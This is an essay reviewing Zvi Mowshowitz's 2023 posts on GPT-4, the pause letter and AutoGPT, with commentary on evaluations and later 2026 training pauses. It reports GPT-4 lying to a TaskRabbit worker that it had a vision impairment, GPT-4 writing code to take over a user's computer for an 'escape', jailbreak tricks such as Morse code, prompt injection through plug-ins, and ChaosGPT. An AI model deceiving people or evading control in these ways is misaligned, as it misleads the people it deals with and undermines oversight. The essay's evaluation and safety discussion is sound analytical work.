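# Zvi Mowshowitz's spring 2023 posts on GPT-4, the pause letter and AutoGPT

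## What were these posts, and what did they make of GPT-4?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose blog is called Don't Worry About the Vase. He came to AI from outside the field. He was a professional Magic: The Gathering player and is in the game's Hall of Fame, and he also worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company. He belongs to the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, whose members had long argued about the dangers of advanced AI.

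In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, Sydney, to its search engine Bing, and users soon posted transcripts in which it made many threats and declared its love to a New York Times reporter. Mowshowitz began his weekly series with *AI #1*, where he collected these transcripts and the week's other AI news for readers who did not know LessWrong's ideas, and warned them that he was an amateur. He followed it with a numbered roundup each week, covering a wide range of topics. *AI #4*, for example, has thirty-three sections, on subjects from alignment plans to dating bots, and many items get only a link and a line or two of comment. He wrote separate posts about events that needed more argument.

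OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Mowshowitz's roundup *AI #4* appeared the following week. On 23 March OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. By the end of the month the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training stronger models, and a developer had released AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 set its own tasks. Mowshowitz wrote separately about the plug-ins, the letter and AutoGPT, and his roundups continued through June.

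GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. OpenAI trained it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training rewards the kind of answers they rate highly. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking its own actions. GPT-4 in a chat window was not an agent, but a programmer could build one around it with scaffolding, which is ordinary code that gives the model memory, tools and a loop to run in. Mowshowitz is interested in all this because of existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future. He calls work against it "AI NotKillEveryoneism" to distinguish it from safety work such as stopping chatbots from swearing.

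### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

GPT-4 impressed Mowshowitz, within limits. It did well on most of the exams OpenAI gave it, but he also passed on a report that it had solved all ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones of similar difficulty. Its training data ended in September 2021, so it had probably seen answers to the older problems, and he wanted people to check whether other benchmarks had the same flaw.

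He was more impressed by how OpenAI had built it. The company had predicted some of GPT-4's performance in advance, using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. He thought OpenAI had chosen predictable methods over ones that might have worked better, and he considered this a real safety measure, though he allowed that the company might only have wanted to use its computing budget well. He also noted that such predictions seem to work for problems the smaller models can sometimes solve. They can't be used to anticipate an ability those models lack altogether, and a dangerous new ability could easily be of that kind.

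The finding that bothered him was about calibration, the match between how sure a forecaster is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers a 70% chance of being correct, about seventy of them will be. GPT-4 came close to this after it had learned to predict text, but was much worse after RLHF. Some loss is to be expected, because text prediction penalises a model for putting too much probability on the wrong word, so accurate probabilities score best, whereas RLHF rewards whatever the raters like.

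Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's graph of GPT-4's calibration after RLHF resembled the way people judge probabilities. People tend to sort chances into a few bins (highly unlikely, plausible, fifty-fifty, probably) and ignore the rest of the scale. He reckoned that a GPT-4 trader on a prediction market would pay too much for long shots and sell near-certainties too cheaply, much as human traders do, with the crossover at around 35%. He predicted that if RLHF had replaced good calibration with the human sort, it had probably strengthened other human errors as well, including scope insensitivity (giving much the same answer whether a problem affects a thousand people or a million), the sunk cost fallacy, and the habit of finding a story more likely as it gains plausible details. He wanted someone to run the classic bias experiments on the model before and after RLHF, and to see whether other developers'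 models showed the same distortion.

The proposal is better than the evidence behind it, which is one graph with a human-looking curve. The graph does not show that the model got the curve from its human raters, because training that rewards preferred answers could distort the probabilities without making the model copy human psychology. The experiments he asked for would help distinguish between these explanations. In the meantime, since RLHF had made the model's probability estimates worse, he suggested having the finished model write candidate answers and the pre-RLHF version estimate how likely each one is to be right.

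RLHF was also OpenAI's main tool for getting GPT-4 to refuse requests. The company reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, which Mowshowitz described as an 82% fall in fun. He objected partly to the method. A second model sorted GPT-4's answers by a written rubric (a refusal in the approved style, a refusal in some other style, disallowed content, or a safe answer), and the training rewarded refusals of harmful requests. He expected GPT-4 to learn one stock refusal, useless to the person asking, and to give it in many cases where nobody wanted a refusal.

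It did not stop determined users either. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and people had jailbreaks working on GPT-4 within days. They wrote in Morse code, or gave the model a side task as a distraction. OpenAI printed two examples in its own paper. Mowshowitz concluded that it would be impossible to remove all jailbreaks "unless an unexpected innovation is found", so this strategy would never make a model safe in any sense he cared about. In 2026 jailbreaks still exist, but good ones have become expensive for at least the best-defended models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. On the same leaderboard, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

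### The ARC evaluation

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 that described the model's risks, the tests run on it and the safeguards added. Much of the card dealt with harmful information. Mowshowitz was impatient with a good deal of that material and asked readers to imagine applying the same standard to the printing press. The card also described a test of the kind he did care about, run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit to which OpenAI had given early access. ARC's evaluations team, which was led by Beth Barnes and later became the separate organisation METR, wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

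GPT-4 can only produce text, so ARC put it inside a read-execute-print loop, in which a program reads what the model writes, executes any commands, adds the results to the model's input, and repeats. This let GPT-4 run code, reason in writing before it acted, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether such a program, running on a cloud computing service with a little money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and getting help from people through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

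According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was "ineffective at autonomously replicating, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down" in preliminary tests.

Most of the attention went to TaskRabbit instead. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, with a laugh, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker supplied the answer. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human in the physical world". Mowshowitz similarly read the exchange as a model lying to a person because the lie was useful for a task.

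*The TaskRabbit example*, a later, longer account from ARC Evals, shows people doing much more of the work. In the opening prompt, ARC told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service called 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a human to create one. ARC also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher acted as the browser. The model wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and the researcher carried them out, interpreting unclear ones generously, and typed back what the screen showed.

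GPT-4 wrote a reasonable advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who made the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. ARC Evals' researcher deleted this reasoning and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot. When it sent a second one, the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and it lied. GPT-4 later left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it returned to the login page, and the researcher stopped there.

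People supplied the goal, the method, the false name and one of the important decisions, but GPT-4 came up with the vision impairment itself and wrote out its reason for inventing an excuse. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4, in a role that already involved a false identity, would make up a fitting lie without being asked to. GPT-4 never managed to log in, so the episode is poor evidence that it could carry out a plan in the world.

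Mowshowitz did not have the longer account when he wrote, but he suggested a control worth running, in which a human would send the same request thirty times and count how many workers helped without asking, how many helped after an excuse, and how many refused. He guessed that most would help even if the messages obviously came from a machine, in which case the lie had made little difference. He was similarly careful about another story from that week, in which the psychologist Michal Kosinski asked GPT-4 whether it needed help escaping and got working code for taking over his computer. Mowshowitz granted that Kosinski had led GPT-4 toward this, but pointed out that GPT-4 had gone along with it.

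### Too weak, too late, and still worth doing

Mowshowitz objected mainly to what ARC's test left out, and little of his criticism concerned TaskRabbit. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and he thought it safe to assume that somebody would eventually fine-tune GPT-4 to seek power, if only out of curiosity. That would require OpenAI to offer fine-tuning or lose control of the model. ARC also did not test the version that OpenAI released. According to OpenAI, that version had a longer context window, so it could take in more text at once, and was better at solving problems, and shortcomings in both areas had been among the things limiting the earlier versions. Mowshowitz wrote that checking a model, improving it and then releasing it without checking again was a very good way to get into trouble.

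Mowshowitz was angriest about the word "probably" in OpenAI's system card, which reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. He compared this to announcing that an experiment will probably not ignite the atmosphere, and held that nobody should deploy a model on those terms. He did not want literal certainty and would have settled for "almost certainly". I think "probably" was accurate, and that this makes his complaint stronger, because OpenAI had not run a test that could have met his standard. A test of an earlier model, without fine-tuning, cannot support much more than "probably" about a later and better one.

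John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that even a better test would come too late. ARC had written that if GPT-4 had shown the abilities it tested for, it expected the labs to act at once to secure and contain their systems. Wentworth replied that by then the moment to stop has probably passed. Labs train models with various degrees of internet access, so a model that can act on its own is already a problem during training. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after release, for example by having it reason step by step. He therefore thought labs should hold back a model that almost has these abilities. Mowshowitz agreed and added that if a model comes anywhere near having them, even training its successor is highly dangerous.

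ARC did not really dispute any of this. Its founder, Paul Christiano, said that the evaluations did not yet give convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and that fine-tuning might be the most important missing piece. He preferred to see them as practice in running evaluations and in building institutions that could run them. Barnes, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, confirmed that this had been a trial run and was never meant to stop a dangerous model. Her longer-term aim was close to what Wentworth wanted. She said in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that someone should check whether potentially very dangerous systems are safe before anyone builds them, and certainly before they get access to the internet.

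That answer satisfied Mowshowitz, and it explains how he could criticize the test harshly and still be "very pleased" with it. He did not believe that GPT-4 was the model that mattered. If it had been, he wrote, OpenAI's efforts would have been entirely inadequate. Since it wasn't, he looked at whether a leading lab would let outsiders test for the frightening possibilities at all, while one could still argue that there was no need. OpenAI had done so, and he called it the first serious rehearsal, with more to come, "probably". A flawed test is still useful if people fix its faults before the model that matters arrives, but this argument assumes that there will be enough tests before then and that somebody will notice which one is the last.

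ARC Evals reported in *Managing risks of our own work* that the author of AutoGPT had drawn inspiration from the system card's description of the test, a result nobody had planned.

OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 would push competitors to hurry and cut corners on safety, so it recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and method of sale would affect this. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would each reduce the acceleration. OpenAI answered that quiet launches had not worked very well in the past. About the delay, it said only that it had already spent six months on safety work, and it didn't explain why it wouldn't spend six more. Mowshowitz turned the passage into a short comic dialogue in which OpenAI repeatedly asks what it can do and rejects the answer. He credited the company, though, for asking and for printing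 a reply that made its decision look worse.

### Plug-ins and a correction

Nine days after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to outside services and tools. Twelve companies supplied plug-ins, among them Expedia, Instacart, Wolfram and Zapier, and OpenAI added two of its own, a web browser and an interpreter that runs code. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms. The interpreter ran in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet connection. OpenAI's testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text hidden in a web page, email or file and follows it as if the user had written it.

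Mowshowitz responded in a separate post, *GPT-4 Plugs In*, and his tone had changed since the week before. He wrote that the testers had found "tons of problems, while checking for the wrong kind of problem". He also thought the restrictions were inadequate, because a user could get around the limits on one plug-in by switching on another, and Zapier's plug-in connected the model to a person's private accounts.

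He was at first fairly calm, though, about how much danger plug-ins added. Programmers could already send requests to GPT-4 from their own software through its API, in any loop they liked. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, it was already too late to prevent that. Plug-ins mostly extended the ability to people who could not write code and who would assume that OpenAI had thought the matter through. He also worried about everyone getting into bad habits.

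A reader on LessWrong called this "straight misinformation". The reader argued that a programmer can describe a tool to GPT-4 in the prompt, but a model that misunderstands the description will keep making the same mistake because it does not learn between conversations. OpenAI could train the model to use tools well, and a blog post by Stephen Wolfram, whose company had built one of the first plug-ins, indicated that it had. Mowshowitz asked the reader to just say "this is wrong" next time. He read Wolfram's post and rewrote his own, saying that he had been wrong to think plug-ins worked through prompts and that the new system was "substantially stronger than improvised alternatives". He still doubted that it was a fundamental shift in what one could build, but he thought the practical effect for ordinary users would be huge.

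He may have conceded slightly too much. He now thought one advantage of the training was that it saved room in the context window, because nobody would have to explain each tool to the model. But OpenAI stated that ChatGPT received the documentation for every plug-in a user had switched on, as part of the conversation. Most likely both accounts are true, and OpenAI trained the model to use tools while still describing each one in the prompt. In that case the reader was right about the training, and Mowshowitz's first picture of the mechanism was more incomplete than wrong.

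The huge effect on ordinary users was slow to arrive. In June the software developer Simon Willison noted in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (2023) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said plug-ins had yet to find a market. Willison added that he used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not kept using any plug-ins from other companies.

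## What did Mowshowitz think of the pause letter and the interviews around it?

In the last week of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, the labs and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Work on existing models could continue.

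According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By 31 March more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives had signed. Signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. For a while the list also included several people who had never signed, because the letter got out early and someone added their names. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, argued against the pause in a joint video, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

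Mowshowitz responded to the letter within days in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023). He was happy that it existed and that people were signing it. He did not expect a pause but would have been thrilled to get one, even though he thought it would barely slow AI down.

### A pause that would delay almost nothing

The Institute's request covered only the training of stronger models, and Mowshowitz counted at most four organisations that could train one in the next six months. They could keep gathering data, fine-tuning their existing models and connecting them to plug-ins. OpenAI could put its spare computing power into GPT-4, then train GPT-5 six months later using methods that had improved for nearly six months. He therefore had little patience with people who predicted terrible damage to progress. He also thought a GPT-5 trained that spring was unlikely to threaten humanity, so the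 pause would not directly prevent much harm either.

Mowshowitz wanted the pause as practice in coordination, though he thought it would achieve little in itself. He saw ARC's test of GPT-4 in much the same way. Labs often fail to coordinate because none of them expects the others to, and he thought labs that had stopped together once would find it easier to do so again. He agreed with Jess Riedel, a physicist, that people who want coordination later should start while it still seems too early. The model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments on recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them.

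He also thought the Institute had picked the right thing to pause, which was the training of leading models. Training one is slow and expensive, and takes specialised equipment, expertise and good data. Everything after that is easy by comparison, even for a rogue group. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4, and almost none for Meta's Llama, which was already circulating freely.

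These arguments are hard to combine. If a lab gives up almost nothing by pausing, its agreement is poor evidence that it would also stop when it had much to lose. Mowshowitz came close to addressing this problem when he said he disliked signalling without substance, and he answered that carrying out a pause would be substance enough. That may be right, since the labs would have had to agree on what counted as a stronger model and how to check one another. But the benefit would then come from the negotiating and checking, and he said very little about how either would work.

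### The sentence he would have written

Mowshowitz first complained that the Institute had mixed two kinds of danger. In one paragraph it asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate fulfilling jobs, and whether humans should build minds that might replace them. He took both dangers seriously but thought they needed very different responses. He was sure the Institute had mixed them on purpose, because a pause in training could be a first step against either.

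The letter did not work very well as a way of winning allies. The linguist Emily Bender attacked the Institute for its longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored versions of the same problems that were already hurting people. Mowshowitz concluded that it would win over few of those who cared about near-term harms. The economist Adam Ozimek objected to using a pause to protect jobs, and Mowshowitz agreed that it would be a terrible way to do so.

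His biggest worry was the burden of proof. The Institute wrote that developers should build powerful systems only when "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". He thought no technology with wide social effects could pass this test, so the rule was close to a ban, and he compared it to the way American regulators treat drugs and nuclear power. He was willing to consider a ban, but he wanted anyone who favoured one to say so instead of asking a company to prove that its model wouldn't take people's jobs.

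He proposed instead that developers build powerful systems only when "certain that the new system can be contained" and that it poses no existential risk, and that they not deploy them without robust public risk assessments. This rule is narrower than the Institute's, since nobody would have to show that a model did more good than harm. But he also replaced "confident" with "certain", and nobody in 2023 had a test that could make a developer certain that a much stronger model met either condition. Read literally, his rule is at least as close to a ban as the Institute's. The Institute's rule was also less absolute than he suggested, because it said that the confidence required should grow with the size of a system's potential effects.

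Later in the same post, he relaxed his standard to "acceptably little" existential risk, backed by many robust checks. That rule is more workable and probably what he meant.

### The objections

Mowshowitz saw Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, as the de facto leader of the opposition. *AI #5* recounts that Cowen had argued earlier that week for going ahead with more advanced AI, both out of "radical agnosticism" about where it would lead and because of China. He argued against the letter that regulation rarely works as intended, that temporary government programmes tend to become permanent, and that America might lose its lead to China. He also asked why the signatories had not worked out the politics.

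Mowshowitz thought this last demand was absurd for a two-page letter. He compared it to refusing to call for a ceasefire until everyone has agreed on the trade deal that will follow the peace. When Cowen later asked what would happen to small projects that might be curing cancer, Mowshowitz replied, correctly, that they would continue, because the Institute had asked for nothing that would stop them.

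Mowshowitz's argument that no law was needed was much weaker. Cowen had asked whether a pause could win in American politics, and Mowshowitz answered that it did not have to, because a handful of labs would simply agree to it: "No one is suggesting this first step would be enforced politically." But the Institute had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, in a clause that Mowshowitz had reprinted in full near the top of his post. He used the same mistaken premise to dismiss the worry about temporary programmes and to argue that the high cost of government enforcement did not apply to the first six months. His reply holds for a voluntary pause, but he did not expect one to happen. If the labs refuse, only the moratorium remains, and Cowen's doubts about government apply to it in full.

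Mowshowitz's argument about China was stronger, at least for a six-month pause. He could not name a Chinese developer able to train a system beyond GPT-4 in that time, and the Future of Life Institute also thought six months was too short for others to catch up. In April China published draft rules for generative AI, and he took their severity as a sign that China would be eager to negotiate. He conceded that the rules were more about ideological control than existential risk. A government that restricts what chatbots may say about politics may still want the strongest models for itself, so the draft was weak evidence that China would want a treaty.

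The quarrel with Cowen continued when the blogger Scott Alexander accused him of reasoning that since nobody knows what AI will do, it must be safe to proceed. Cowen called this a gross misrepresentation and said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI was coming anyway. Mowshowitz thought they were answering different questions, one about what powerful AI would do and the other about whether anyone could stop it. He sided with Alexander, who had pointed out that people did not give up on fighting climate change just because China kept burning coal.

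Mowshowitz most respected the critique of the letter by Matthew Barnett, who had a public bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about how soon AI would get As on Caplan's exams. One of Barnett's concerns was hardware overhang. Chipmakers would keep making chips during a pause, and a developer that resumed training with all the accumulated computing power could produce a sudden jump in ability, with less warning than steady progress would have given. Mowshowitz accepted this concern for long pauses but dismissed it for a six-month one.

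But even the pause he described as harmless would create a small overhang. He expected GPT-5 to arrive six months late with almost six months' worth of improvement, and a longer delay would make that jump larger. The Institute had asked for *at least* six months, and Mowshowitz valued the pause mainly as preparation for later restraint, so the overhang objection applies to the wider plan even if it doesn't apply to the first six months. His reply, that there were no easy answers and that the alternative was a full-speed race, might justify accepting the risk of an overhang but does not reduce it.

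Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when to resume. Mowshowitz's answer to the first question was an emphatic no, because the printing press could not have taken control of the future, though he admitted that the Institute's talk of propaganda and jobs invited the comparison. On the second, he said six months was a guess at a period long enough to be useful and short enough for the labs to accept. That answer is candid and fairly persuasive, since any negotiator has to name some period.

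Mowshowitz would let the labs resume once many robust checks showed that models were nowhere near the dangerous thresholds, but he did not say what the thresholds were or who would do the checking. The Future of Life Institute expected the wider reforms to take longer than the six-month pause. The labs might well have had no agreed test for deciding whether to go on when the pause ended.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, worried that calling for a pause so early would make people less likely to heed a later alarm. Mowshowitz reported this worry but did not answer it. It applies especially to him, because he also thought the next model was probably safe. Most readers would have taken the letter for an alarm, since the Institute wrote of an "out-of-control race" and a possible loss of control over civilisation. That would have weakened any reply that the letter was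 only asking for a rehearsal.

### Yudkowsky in *Time*, and on the air

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In his *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that humanity would not be able to learn from a failed first attempt. He wanted an international ban on large training runs. Governments would track the chips and, as a last resort, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

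Mowshowitz wrote a separate post about Yudkowsky's essay the following week. He thought its proposal was the only sane one for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about the danger. He shared most of those beliefs, thought human extinction was a substantial possibility, and strongly supported global limits on the size of training runs. But he did not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and he saw other ways people might survive, most of which depended on dangerous systems being harder to build than feared. He would also have left out the two sentences that everyone quoted, and he thought at least two of Yudkowsky's later answers to hypothetical questions were wrong and unwise.

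Many critics had accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some of calling for nuclear strikes. Mowshowitz defended him on both counts. He argued that governments ultimately back every law and treaty with force, and that wanting a treaty enforced is not inciting anyone to attack a laboratory. That defence is sound, but he was less convincing about what enforcement would involve. In his post on the letter, he had agreed that effective government enforcement would be a dystopian nightmare and said he had "no idea" how to avoid one. A week later he believed that enforcement could work without such a nightmare, but he did not explain what had changed his mind.

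Yudkowsky also talked for several hours on Lex Fridman's podcast. Mowshowitz reported that regular readers would already know most of the content, apart from some thoughts about whether machines might one day be sentient, and that he was more interested in watching Yudkowsky try to explain it. He learned more about Fridman from the next such interview, with the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, whom he described as the version that sounds like a normal person. There, Fridman kept guessing at what Yudkowsky would say, and the guesses persuaded Mowshowitz that Fridman was curious and well-meaning but had mostly not understood Yudkowsky.

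In other interviews that April, the letter's supporters described the danger very differently. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Institute, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that each new large model had between a 1% and a 50% chance of killing everyone, and his best guess was 7%. He would have put the risk from training GPT-4 at no less than 1%. Mowshowitz praised the interview but thought that GPT-4's risk had been close to zero. Musk, who had signed the letter, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson a few weeks later that he would start an AI lab. He said its model would seek the truth and would spare humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. Mowshowitz answered that flourishing humans were unlikely to be the *most* interesting thing an AI could make out of the solar system. He also thought that adding another lab to the race made everyone's death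 substantially more likely.

Aaronson said in an interview that the conversation would change the first time an AI really deceived someone. Mowshowitz had heard too many such predictions and expected people to shrug, since they already put up with phishing emails.

He was harshest about Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter that April. LeCun thought it irresponsible to frighten people with talk of extinction, and he cited corporate law as an example of how society keeps powerful entities in line. Mowshowitz recorded the exchange in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, where he called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense" and accused him of bad faith. He also shared a good counterexample from the forecaster Daniel Eth, who pointed out that the East India Company, one of the first large corporations, raised armies and conquered a large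 part of the world.

The counterexample weakens the argument from corporate law, but it does not show that LeCun was arguing in bad faith. Mowshowitz had paraphrased him as saying that superintelligent machines would pose zero risk. A reader pointed out that LeCun had not said this in the linked tweet, and Mowshowitz edited the line. Elsewhere LeCun had said that if researchers could not find a way to make such systems safe, they would not deploy them. That is a claim about how much warning people will get and how companies will respond, and Mowshowitz could have disputed it on many grounds. Instead, he promised to stop covering LeCun unless LeCun's views changed or his actions became much more important.

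### No pause in 2023, two short ones in 2026

The labs never agreed to the pause. In mid-April, though, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. He thought parts of the letter were good but did not consider a pause useful, and he expected future gains to come less from making models larger. Mowshowitz noted drily that one could almost say OpenAI was pausing. He said the reason was that OpenAI was not yet ready to train GPT-5 in a useful way, not the letter or any concern for safety. He had assumed as much when he wrote that OpenAI would lose nothing by waiting six months.

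Mowshowitz read too much into the news. He cited it alongside China's draft rules and urged people who had called a pause impossible to change their minds, since the company and China had both done something like one. But a company that is not ready to train a model gives up nothing by waiting, and its waiting is little evidence of what it will do once it is ready. His other comment has aged better. He warned that progress would become harder to police if it came to depend on cleverer methods instead of ever larger training runs, because a limit on training works only while the dangerous runs are big enough to find.

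In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This met one of Mowshowitz's 2023 complaints, because the Institute now explicitly asked for a ban. His view had not softened by the time of The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, recorded after failures in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. In it he discussed the need to pace frontier development and why modest prudence might not be enough.

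OpenAI did pause some training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

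These pauses went further than the letter in that OpenAI stopped evaluating its strongest models as well as training them, but they were much smaller in most other ways. OpenAI chose when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and the September halt lasted eleven days and followed an accident. The Institute had wanted every leading developer to stop together, before anything went wrong, for long enough to agree on rules that outsiders would audit. No competitor had to trust OpenAI or stop alongside it, so the pauses did not give the labs the practice in coordination that had led Mowshowitz to support the letter.

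## Why did Mowshowitz welcome AutoGPT when it had achieved almost nothing?

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. By mid-April it was the top project there. In *On AutoGPT* (2023), Mowshowitz is rude about its results but glad that it exists.

### How the loop worked

A user described the agent they wanted in ordinary English and listed up to five goals for it. AutoGPT then prompted GPT-4 to list tasks that would serve those goals and rank them. AutoGPT carried out the top task with tools such as a web browser and saved the result. GPT-4 then used the result to add or change tasks and rank the list again, and the cycle repeated. If the goal was to compare the prices of popular kettles, the first task might be to search for best-seller lists, and the results might lead GPT-4 to add a task for each kettle. By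 default the user had to approve every step, according to Gizmodo's *Yo dawg, I heard you like AI…*, but could let the program run freely.

GPT-4 can take in only so much text at once, so a long task needs a memory outside the model. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, explained that these programs used Pinecone, a database that finds stored text related to the current task. The programs could then paste old results back into GPT-4's input.

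Mowshowitz had at first confused AutoGPT with a similar program, BabyAGI. In his roundup the week before, he wrote that a venture capitalist who did not code had made AutoGPT in a few days, with GPT-4 writing the program. That venture capitalist was Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small investment firm in Seattle, who had made BabyAGI after trying to automate an entire start-up. Fast Company Middle East reported that Nakajima cut the program down to 105 lines before sharing it. Like AutoGPT, BabyAGI wrote, ranked and worked through tasks, but its original version only produced text, while AutoGPT could act on the internet. Mowshowitz corrected himself in *On AutoGPT*, though he called the other program "BabyGPT". The mistake barely affected his argument that agents were easy to build, because BabyAGI is the better example of that.

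### "Nothing, absolutely nothing"

People posted videos of these programs looking for sales leads, and others used them to prepare for podcasts or debug software. Somebody connected AutoGPT to a bitcoin wallet. Mowshowitz wrote that AutoGPT had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then admitted that this was not quite fair, since some people found it faster than GPT-4 alone for market research. But it got distracted, confused or stuck in loops, and left things half finished. GPT-4 or Bing could already do most of what it did well if a person kept prompting them. He also noticed that few users were boasting about results, though people online usually boast freely.

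The prodding probably mattered more than it seemed to. In the comments on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), a LessWrong post from the same weeks, one user who had spent several days trying both programs said the programs went off track even when writing blog posts from a list. The user concluded that they had been underestimating how much their own hints and corrections helped in ordinary chats. Another commenter suspected AutoGPT's memory, which pasted in up to 2,500 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of related old text and could swamp the original instruction if it picked the wrong text.

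Mowshowitz gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how quickly small failure rates compound. Suppose a job has twenty steps and one failure ruins it. A model that completes each step correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will finish the job about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will finish it about 82% of the time. A user asking single questions would see only a modest difference between the two models, but only the second would make a usable agent.

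If an agent could always tell when a step had failed and make one fresh attempt, its success rate per step would rise from 90% to 99%, because both attempts would fail only one time in a hundred. An agent that repeats the same failed step in a loop gets no such benefit. Real steps are also not independent, and an early mistake saved in memory can spoil everything after it.

This fits how Mowshowitz expected agents to improve. AutoGPT splits a task into smaller ones until each is small enough for GPT-4 to do directly. Once larger subtasks work reliably, a programmer can treat each one as a single step and combine several into a larger task, so he expected ability to rise in jumps. But five of the 82% jobs in a row would all succeed only about 37% of the time, so each layer has to work very well before the next is much use.

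### The agent overhang

At the end of March, Mowshowitz had been appalled by the whole idea. In *AI #5* he quoted Microsoft researchers who called giving language models "agency and intrinsic motivation" an important direction for research. He had already called founding a new AI capabilities company the worst thing anyone could do, and he now added that this was the worst thing such a company could work on. A week later, with people busily turning GPT-4 into agents, he wrote that he was happy to see them working hard at it. By the time of *On AutoGPT* he was surer still. His argument was roughly this:

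1. People will turn language models into agents, whatever anyone advises.
2. Agents built on current models are weak and can do only limited damage.
3. If agents improve gradually, their early failures will give people warnings and chances to correct mistakes.
4. If people wait until models are extremely capable, the first agents will be dangerous and nobody will have had any practice with weaker ones. This is the agent overhang.
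5. So people should build agents now.

He would have preferred a world without agents, where people might ask a vastly superhuman model how to build safe fusion plants and get an answer from something that had no goals of its own. He was not sure such a world was possible, since a model might start behaving like an agent during training, before anyone wrapped code around it. But he thought deliberately wrapping code around models would certainly bring agents sooner and was impossible to prevent. His evidence was ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT that somebody had told to destroy humanity. It got nowhere, but he thought it at least partly answered people who asked why an AI would want to kill everyone, because it showed that some human would tell it to.

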